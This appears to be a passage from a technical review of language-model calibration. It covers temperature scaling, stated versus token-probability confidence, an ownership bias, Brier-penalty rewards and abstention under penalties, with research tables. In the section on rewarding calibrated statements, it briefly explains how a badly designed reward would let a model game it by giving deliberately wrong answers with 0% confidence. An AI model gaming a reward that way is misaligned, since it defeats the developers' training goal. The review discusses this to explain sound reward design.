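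Overfitting is a second possible cause. A small dataset usually contains only one response to each prompt. After several epochs a model can begin to memorise these responses, and the training loss is then lowest when each gets a probability of 1. The model also gives extreme probabilities on new questions, where its answers are often wrong, so the loss on new data rises. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same idea to explain why base models are so consistently calibrated. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of image classifiers care more about classification errors and often train past that point, and some of their networks are severely overconfident. The deterioration that Zhu and colleagues saw with further epochs looks like overfitting.

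Zhu and colleagues did not measure calibration on held-out Alpaca prompts, which would help separate the two explanations. If a model is calibrated on those prompts but not on MMLU, the problem is a mismatch between the tuning data and the test questions. If it is miscalibrated on both, it has probably overfitted. The results are compatible with the theory, but they show that cross-entropy alone is not enough to protect calibration. The tuning data also have to be broad or close to the eventual questions, and training has to stop before the model overfits.

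The conversational format may also contribute, regardless of the loss function used in training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user.

### Exaggerated or lost

A correction after training can restore a model's original token probabilities if post-training only exaggerated them. But if post-training makes the model give right and wrong answers the same high probability, the token probabilities no longer distinguish the two, and no fixed rescaling can recover the difference.

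For models that answer directly, the evidence suggests that post-training exaggerates differences in confidence rather than erasing them. A single temperature worked on three evaluations of Kadavath and colleagues' model, which would not have happened if the model had lost the differences between its confident and less confident answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) concluded that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions but still predict which answers are correct. Comparing AUROC before and after post-training would measure any loss most directly, but most of these comparisons give only calibration curves or calibration errors.

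Other models have responded less well to a single temperature. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, tested preference-trained chat models and compared a single temperature with one that changes from token to token. Their results for the two 7-billion-parameter models were:

| Model and questions | ECE, no correction | ECE, single temperature | ECE, adaptive temperature |
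|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The gains in the middle column are small partly because of how the researchers chose the temperature. They fitted it on all the response tokens in a general set of instructions, and only a few of those tokens carry an answer or a fact. The temperature is therefore a compromise across commas, function words and names. A temperature fitted directly on MMLU questions might have done much better on MMLU.

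The adaptive method adds a layer to the network that uses the model's internal activations to set a temperature for each token. During training, if the model's most likely token matches the token in the data, the loss falls as that token's probability rises. If it does not match, the loss falls as the probabilities become more even across the vocabulary. The layer was trained on the same general instructions as the single temperature, yet it reduced calibration error on all three sets of test questions. This suggests that the chat models' activations still carry information about likely mistakes, even where the token probabilities do not reflect it.

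Neither method changes a model's accuracy when it picks the most likely option, because dividing all of a question's logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. But even a single temperature can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.62. On a four-option question, it gives its answer 0.70 and each alternative 0.10. At T = 2.5, the first answer's probability becomes 0.55 and the second's becomes 0.42, which reverses their order. Such reversals cannot happen if every question has exactly two options. Otherwise, temperature scaling can raise or lower AUROC.

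On TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues' adaptive method lowered the ECE of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat model from 0.150 to 0.061, but the Brier score stayed at 0.200. Accuracy was also unchanged, so the better calibration probably came with worse discrimination between right and wrong answers. A single temperature reached almost the same ECE, 0.065, with a better Brier score of 0.185, which made it the better correction here for deciding which answers to trust.

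### Reasoning models and the last token

Reasoning models pose a different problem, because the reasoning trace usually determines the answer before the model writes it. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses to each question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, before doing any training of their own. The final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of responses on CommonsenseQA, and in 94.6% to 99.8% on a content-moderation task. These models already write reasoning traces and appear to be post-trained, so they are not base models in the usual sense.

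The researchers then compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning on checked answers. Their method, GRPO, samples a group of responses and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They left out the KL penalty, which corresponds to β = 0 in the earlier formula. On CommonsenseQA they found:

| Qwen3 model | Before: accuracy, ECE | Supervised tuning: accuracy, ECE | Reinforcement learning: accuracy, ECE |
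|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| 4 billion | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 |
| 8 billion | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |

The smallest model's calibration error fell from 29.9 to 24.4 points after reinforcement learning. If all of this error is overconfidence, it fell because accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%, not because the model became less confident. Its mean confidence was about 97% before training (67.5 + 29.9) and 98% after it (73.7 + 24.4).

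Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning could not have fixed this, because it can only make some of the model's existing responses more likely. Almost none of those responses had a moderate probability on the answer.

The supervised models differed from the others both in training method and in answering immediately instead of reasoning first. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from leaving out the reasoning trace, whatever the training method. The models were overconfident from the start, so the table is not evidence that reinforcement learning made well-calibrated models overconfident.

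In reasoning models, the answer token's probability loses information about the model's uncertainty. Some of that information may remain in the variation between traces. When Nakkiran and colleagues sampled whole chains of reasoning, agreement between the answers was often well below 100%, although it was poorly calibrated on mathematics. Recovering this information requires sampling many full responses to the same question, which takes much more compute than reading one probability.

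### Repairs during training

Developers can also change the training itself. The simplest option is supervised tuning on the target task, but in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments it produced models that were about 3 percentage points less accurate, on average across tasks and model sizes, than those trained with reinforcement learning. They therefore propose a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and also directly adjusts the probability of the answer token. They report that it lowers ECE by up to 9 percentage points while preserving the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a reduction of that size would leave the smallest model in the table with an ECE of about 0.15 on CommonsenseQA, twice its ECE after supervised tuning.

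van Niekerk and colleagues use a model's own confidence as the reward. For each question, the model writes ten responses. The researchers rank these by the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the answer, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The method needs no answer key, but it is surprising as a repair for overconfidence because it rewards confidence directly.

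Their figures suggest that it can still reduce calibration error in two ways. For Phi-2, a small model tested on CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.196 as accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.1%. The accuracy gain is large enough to explain the whole improvement. For Gemma 2 on ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy stayed at 97% while ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051. Overconfidence can add at most 0.03 to the ECE of a model that is wrong on only 3% of the questions, so most of the original error must have been underconfidence, which a reward for confidence should reduce.

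The results on mathematics were mixed. Gemma 2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.6% to 88.1%, but its ECE barely changed, from 0.122 to 0.125. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.6%, and its ECE fell only from 0.429 to 0.419. With direct preference optimization instead, Qwen's ECE fell further, to 0.382, but its accuracy dropped to 50.7%.

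## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

A developer who distrusts a post-trained model's token probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. This also works with commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities. Since 2022, researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how good these stated confidence levels are. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how they asked, which answers they asked about, and whether they measured calibration or discrimination.

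### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence number in one reply. Kim and Kang asked for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Alternatively, a researcher can show the model a question with an answer and ask it to rate that answer. The answer can come from the model, another model or the answer key, so the researcher can also see how the model rates answers it would not have given.

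A model can state its confidence by choosing from a scale of phrases instead of giving a number. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced numbers, so "high" counted as 0.83. Researchers choose the conversion, and a poor choice can make a model look miscalibrated.

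P(True) is similar to stated confidence, but it is the probability of the token "True" rather than a figure that the model writes. The two measures can give very different results. For the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 with P(True) and 0.41 with stated percentages on the same exam questions.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that combines the two. The model starts to write its confidence as "0.", and the researchers read the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. They average the digits, weighted by probability, counting each as the middle of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85. If 8 has a probability of 0.5, 9 has 0.3 and 6 has 0.2, the result is 0.84. A written reply would show only one of these digits,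 without the rest of the distribution.

A model can also fail to state its confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that, after one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in fewer than 5% of replies on three of five question sets, although it usually gave one after other prompts. An average over only the readable replies would hide this failure.

### The early disagreement

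*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that a model could learn to state useful probabilities. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict a confidence from a question and an answer, with measured accuracy as the target.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) then tested preference-trained models without training them further. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities on three question sets, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

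In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models' stated confidence was too high and was less useful than agreement among sampled answers. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, cite them for a failure in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

These findings are compatible. If a model's token probabilities have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30 and its stated confidence has an ECE of 0.15, the stated confidence has half the error but may still be 15 points too high on average. The lower ECE also does not establish which measure better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Agreement among samples can be better than both, but it requires generating many answers.

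### The same answers under different prompts

Another source of disagreement is the effect of the prompt on token probabilities, which Kim and Kang measured. Their paper, which has also appeared as *Protocol Sensitivity in LLM Confidence Calibration*, compares these probabilities with stated confidence for the same answers. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and question set, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the results were:

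| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence appears to discriminate better than token probabilities if a researcher scores answers after the bare question, but worse if the researcher uses the original prompt. Changing the prompt reversed which measure had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie under both prompts. By the same standard, there were also 8 reversals for ECE.

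The two prompts have nearly equal average ECEs but opposite errors. After the bare question, token probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations, and after the original prompt they were too high in all 20. The better prompt therefore depends on the model's accuracy. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

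Most of the change in AUROC came from a plain instruction to give a short guess, and also asking the model to state its confidence added little. So two studies can disagree even if neither prompt mentions confidence. Studies can also differ in which string they score. When Kim and Kang scored the reference answer instead of the model's own, the token probability fell by an average of 0.458 after the original prompt but only 0.048 after the bare question.

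These problems are smaller when the model answers with an option letter. In that format, changing the prompt shifted the difference in AUROC between the two measures by 0.043 on average and never changed which measure was better.

Kim and Kang recommend using the token probability under the prompt that produced the model's own answer to decide whether to show that answer to a user. Under that prompt, token probability had a higher AUROC and a lower ECE on average than stated confidence. This is evidence against using stated confidence in small models that answer briefly without reasoning, the only kind the main experiment covers. Checks on models of up to 72 billion parameters confirmed that the prompt matters.

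### What a stated figure responds to

In another experiment, Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the models write only the probability. The reference answer got just 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same figure in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got a higher one in 22%. Answers of the wrong type, taken from other questions, got an average confidence of 18%, so the stated confidence did depend to some extent on the answer.

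The wording of a correct answer affected how confident models were in it. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, models were 11.4 points more confident in the main form than in the first alternative listed. The main form was also closer to how the models themselves write.

The 5.6-point gap is compatible with an AUROC of 0.702 because AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model can do fairly well by stating less confidence on hard questions. The gap is between two answers to the same question, where that doesn't help. These models' stated confidence probably tracks how hard a question looks much better than whether a particular answer is right. That can be enough for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it is a poor basis for choosing between candidate answers.

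### Overconfidence on hard questions

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee found one of the largest reported gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. They tested five instruction-tuned models of 3.2 to 7.6 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with up to ten options per question. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers.

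| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The models' average stated confidence was roughly 85% to 98%, calculated by adding each model's accuracy to its overconfidence. For Llama and Mistral, the token probabilities were fairly close to the true success rate, but the stated confidence was far from it.

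The result does not carry over to easier material. On four other question sets, the two measures usually had similar ECE or stated confidence had the lower ECE. A model that states about 90% confidence on every question would produce this pattern, because it would look well calibrated on a test where it gets 85% right and very poorly calibrated on one where it gets 20% right. Results from small models on one hard exam also don't show how much a current frontier model would overstate its confidence.

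A fitted curve can correct stated confidence if its relation to accuracy is stable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for confidence phrases from four models. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, cut the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. Temperature-scaled token probabilities had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11. The models' stated confidence also predicted their own abstentions.

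So the raw phrases can be informative even if they are poorly calibrated. Excellent calibration after the correction doesn't show that they are informative, because giving the same figure for every answer can also be calibrated. A correction curve fitted on easy questions, where answers given with "90%" confidence are right 85% of the time, would leave most of the calibration error on MMLU-Pro.

### Answers presented as the model's own

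Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a chat model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the assistant's. They used six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each MMLU question, they presented each of the four options once as the assistant's answer and once as part of the user's message, and asked the model for its confidence each time.

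When an answer was presented as the assistant's, P(True) rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points, stated percentages by 18.1 and ratings on the scale of phrases by 26.8. GPT-5.2's stated percentages also rose, by 11.2 points. The effect appeared on open questions too, though unevenly. On GSM8K, the larger Qwen3 model's stated percentages rose by only 0.7 points.

Because only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

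Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence, which is easy to apply and requires no training. However, three quarters of the answers in the main test were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

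Kim and Kang found a smaller preference related to the answer itself. When a model got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not say where either came from. Familiar content may explain this difference, whereas the experiment on turns kept the content identical and changed only its position.

In the same data, the models' stated confidence was already too high before post-training. The base models' stated percentages had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52, while the probabilities of their option letters had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.10. This would be expected if base models imitate the figures that people write. Post-training raised the ECE of the stated percentages to between 0.41 and 0.71 in the chat format. It also worsened the calibration of the option probabilities, but they remained better calibrated than the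 stated percentages in all six models. The design helped the option probabilities, because they cannot add up to more than 1, while four separately stated percentages can add up to more than 100%.

### Rewarding calibrated statements

Damani and colleagues make stated confidence part of the reward by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual score for correctness. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

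c − (q − c)²

For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model earns most by giving the answer that is likeliest to be right and then stating its true probability. Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Saying "A, 60%" earns 0.36 on average, "A, 90%" earns 0.27, "A, 100%" earns 0.20, and "B, 40%" earns 0.16.

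Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the reward for correctness, the model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty, which scores better than an honest answer with 60% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one brings the problem back, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An honest "A, 60%" would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules work if they are suitably bounded.

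They trained Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the base model, on a modified version of HotpotQA. Its questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets:

| Training and measure | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
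|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness only, token probability | 63.0%, 0.36, 0.72 | 53.9%, 0.42, 0.60 |
| Reward with Brier penalty, stated confidence | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy and overconfidence add up to about 100% on both tests, which means average stated confidence was about 100%. The AUROC of 0.50 is what a model gets by claiming certainty every time. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose, even though average stated confidence also rose, from about 93% to about 100%.

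The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other question sets, it roughly halved the error to 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still high. Part of the improvement on HotpotQA may come from the model learning to detect missing paragraphs, a cue that is not present in the same form in the other sets.

Token probability had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72, in a model whose stated confidence was useless. The token probabilities of that model's answers were almost all far too high, but they still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

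A second model trained to judge the answers also performed well, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. However, its AUROC on the other datasets was only 0.58, and this approach requires running two large models. When the training data was mathematics instead, the Brier penalty lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. First fine-tuning the model on written analyses of uncertainty lowered ECE further, to 0.08 and 0.18, but accuracy on the other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

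Other training methods also work less well on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests a method called CalibSFT. CalibSFT reduced ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones, when stated confidence was averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer.

Calibration training does not have to lower stated confidence on every answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it moved Llama-3-8B's wrong answers from high to low stated confidence. The training mainly changed how the later layers convert internal activations into stated confidence, which suggests that much of the relevant information was already in the model before training.

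The Brier penalty does not calibrate token probabilities. Maximising the average reward still sharpens them, and Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty to limit this. In the example, the ideal trained model would write "A, 60%" every time, so its stated confidence would be 60%, while its token probability and sampling confidence for A would both be 100%.

### Reasoning before rating

Podolak and Verma tested whether a model states its confidence more accurately after reasoning. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's output. They varied how many tokens it could use for reasoning, and added the word "Wait" whenever the reasoning was about to end early. For comparison, they sampled ten short answers per question without reasoning and calculated semantic entropy, which is zero if all the answers have the same meaning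 and rises as their meanings diverge.

The 126 fact-retrieval questions give the clearest comparison, because reasoning hardly changed the answers' accuracy:

| Method on fact-retrieval questions | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |

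Reasoning considerably improved how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, bringing it close to semantic entropy for a similar number of tokens. Stated confidence was still too high, however. Across all 270 questions, a reasoning budget of a few hundred tokens raised accuracy to 63%, while stated confidence averaged about 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. The overall average was roughly 89%, which is 26 points above accuracy.

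Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to estimate its uncertainty by writing out alternatives. To test this, they gave the model's reasoning traces to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict the final answer. With the longest traces, the spread of GPT-4o-mini's predictions identified wrong answers (AUROC 0.841) about as well as the first model's stated confidence did (0.851).

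This shows that the traces contain useful information, but the conclusion goes too far. A model that fails to report its uncertainty may still have it in its activations or token probabilities, and the experiment examined neither. Even without reasoning, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.66, which is above chance. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.57, so they may have predicted errors equally well from partly different information.

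Damani and colleagues found that training with a Brier penalty improved calibration much more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the analysis lowered the ordinarily trained model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it. They also cite a finding that deeper reasoning can make reasoning models more overconfident.

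### Calibrated and faithful statements

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, and faithful if it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. If a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, "I am certain" is faithful but badly calibrated. The model that does best under the Brier penalty is calibrated but unfaithful, because its stated confidence can be 60% for an answer it gives every time.

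In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) measure faithfulness by comparing how certain an answer sounds with its sampling confidence, which is the share of the model's other samples that do not contradict it. They score each answer as 1 minus the difference, group the answers by sampling confidence and average across the groups. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because it scores well when its samples agree and badly when they don't.

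Three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. The models did hedge when asked, but their hedging had little relation to how much their sampled answers varied.

To train faithful hedging, Eikema and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. They rewrote each answer with a phrase that matched its sampling confidence, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, and fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The scores rose to between 0.71 and 0.79, and for one model the gain carried over to two other question sets. That model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The method saves the work of collecting correct answers, but without them it cannot correct a model that is consistently wrong.

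Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, train models to state a confidence that is a compromise between calibration and faithfulness. They set the target by taking the share of correct answers in ten samples and adjusting it for how the wrong answers are distributed. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the target is 25%, whereas a calibrated statement would be near 0% and a faithful one near 100%.

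On the two question sets used for training, this reduced Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.265 to 0.075 and raised its AUROC from 0.594 to 0.642. Training towards the plain share of correct samples gave an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.614, so most of the improvement in calibration did not depend on the adjustment. The adjustment mattered more for Mistral-7B, which had an ECE of 0.078 with it and 0.148 without it.

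Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs the stated confidence to be calibrated, while someone studying the model, or wondering whether asking again would produce a different answer, needs it to be faithful. Faithful confidence is also calibrated when the model's sampling confidence is calibrated, which is more often true of base models answering directly than of the assistants people use.

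### How readers interpret a model's confidence

Most users never see a token probability, so they judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

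A model can mislead people without stating a false probability if it explains a guess as fluently and at the same length as something it knows. Hedging phrases help only if readers and developers understand them the same way. Eikema and colleagues took their phrases from a meta-analysis of how people translate such words into numbers, in which each phrase covers a range. They use "likely" for probabilities above 55% and up to 70%, so a reader who should act only above 60% cannot tell from that word whether to act.

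## Answering or abstaining when errors carry a penalty

Researchers can measure token probabilities and stated confidence without penalizing wrong answers. To test whether a model acts on its uncertainty, they tell it in the prompt that each wrong answer loses λ points, then repeat the same questions with larger penalties. The model's chance of answering each question correctly should hardly change, but the abstention threshold (the confidence below which it should abstain) rises with the penalty.

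Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer on 40 questions out of 100, 80% sure on 30 and 50% sure on the other 30. To maximise its expected score, it should answer every question when the penalty is 0.5, because the confidence threshold for answering is then 33%. It should abstain on 30 questions when the penalty is 2, on 60 when it is 10, and on all 100 when it is 30, which raises the threshold to 97%. If a model's abstention rate stays the same as the penalty rises, either its confidence never falls between the thresholds or the penalty does not affect its decisions.

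### Three skills in one decision

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used four-option questions from MMLU, medical licensing exams (MedQA) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and varied both the reward and the penalty. With +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, answering is better than abstaining only above 89% confidence. With +8 and −1, the threshold is 11%, so even a random guess, which is right 25% of the time, is better than abstaining.

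In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Abstaining is then always the best choice, however confident the model is, so poor confidence estimates can't explain why the models abstained on only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions.

Wu and colleagues divide the task into three skills: answering the question, estimating the probability that the answer is right, and comparing expected values. They tested the last skill separately by giving models a gamble with no question to answer, in which the model could choose one of four options or decline. Across 100 paraphrases of the gamble with the same extreme payoffs, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

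They then tried two ways of guiding a model through the skills. One prompt listed the three steps and asked for them all in one reply. The other method, prompt chaining, used a separate call to the model for each step and passed the results on. The table gives average scores for the six models, on a scale where 1 means answering every question correctly:

| Prompt | MMLU, +1 / −8 | GPQA, +1 / −8 | GPQA, +8 / −1 |
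|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Scoring stated | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Three steps in one reply | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Three steps in separate calls | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Stating the penalty helped only slightly, but separate calls helped a great deal when the penalty for errors was high. They also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. When the penalty was low, separate calls reduced the score because the models still declined some questions on which guessing would have been the better choice.

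Wu and colleagues conclude that the models can compare expected values but fail to do so when the task also requires the other two skills. A trained habit of answering questions could also explain the results. It wouldn't apply to the gambles, which contain no question, or to the last call in the chain, where the model only has to make a decision. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

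Separate calls also can't correct bad confidence estimates. GPT-4o, using separate calls, scored −0.05 on GPQA at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4, although a smaller penalty should allow a higher score. This would happen if GPT-4o often stated a confidence between 80% and 89%, which is enough to answer at a penalty of 4 but not at 8. Its scores without the penalty prompt imply that it answered only about 52% of the GPQA questions correctly.

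### RiskEval

Wang and colleagues tested newer models in January 2026 with a framework called RiskEval. They set penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers and tested ten models on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers told each model the scoring rule but not the threshold, and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. A second model extracted the decision and the confidence from each reply, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was correct.

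Raising the penalty barely changed how often the models abstained. Their accuracy and stated confidence also stayed roughly constant. A second version of the prompt, which told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough, made almost no difference.

A constant stated confidence is what one would want here, but a constant abstention rate is not, because the threshold keeps rising.

### GPT-5-mini on Humanity's Last Exam

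Wang and colleagues average their high-penalty results over all penalties of 10 and above, where the confidence needed to justify answering starts at 91%. GPT-5-mini's mean stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was 67% at these penalties, so it would have declined most of the questions if it had acted on its stated confidence. Its decisions agreed with this threshold rule only 25.6% of the time.

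To compare results across penalties, Wang and colleagues divide the average score by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, and call the result normalised utility. A right answer then counts +0.09 and a wrong one −0.91 at a penalty of 10, and +0.01 and −0.99 at a penalty of 100. At high penalties, normalised utility is therefore close to minus the share of questions the model answers wrongly.

GPT-5-mini's normalised utility was −0.537, which means it answered between 54% and 61% of the questions wrongly. Few models get 40% of this exam right, so it probably abstained on some of the other questions, but it didn't abstain on many more when the penalty rose.

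Wang and colleagues then applied the rule after the models had answered, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold. This raised GPT-5-mini's normalised utility to −0.087, and the model answered about 9% of the questions wrongly. They found improvements for all ten models on this exam and take this as confirmation that the models' confidence is often useful but goes unused.

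However, a model that never answers scores 0, which is better than −0.087. None of the ten models reached 0 on this exam at high penalties, even with the rule imposed. Five of them show why:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Normalised utility, own decisions | Normalised utility, rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
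| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5-nano comes closest to zero because its stated confidence is so low that the rule rejects nearly all its answers. A model that wrote "50%" after every answer would score exactly 0 under the imposed rule, even though its confidence would carry no information. Most of the gain from imposing the rule could therefore come from abstaining more.

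By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have lost 0.462, or 60% of its actual loss, if it had followed its stated confidence perfectly. That part of the loss comes from wrong answers given with very high confidence. Across the ten models, expected calibration error on this exam ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Their stated confidence was too inaccurate to help them choose when to answer, so failing to act on it explains only part of their losses.

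GPQA Diamond provides better evidence for the claim, because several models were fairly well calibrated on it. GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.089 at high penalties, but its decisions agreed with the rule only 16% of the time, so it had a usable confidence estimate and did not act on it. Imposing the rule raised its normalised utility from −0.181 to 0.007. Even the best result was barely better than never answering, because very high thresholds leave few answers worth giving.

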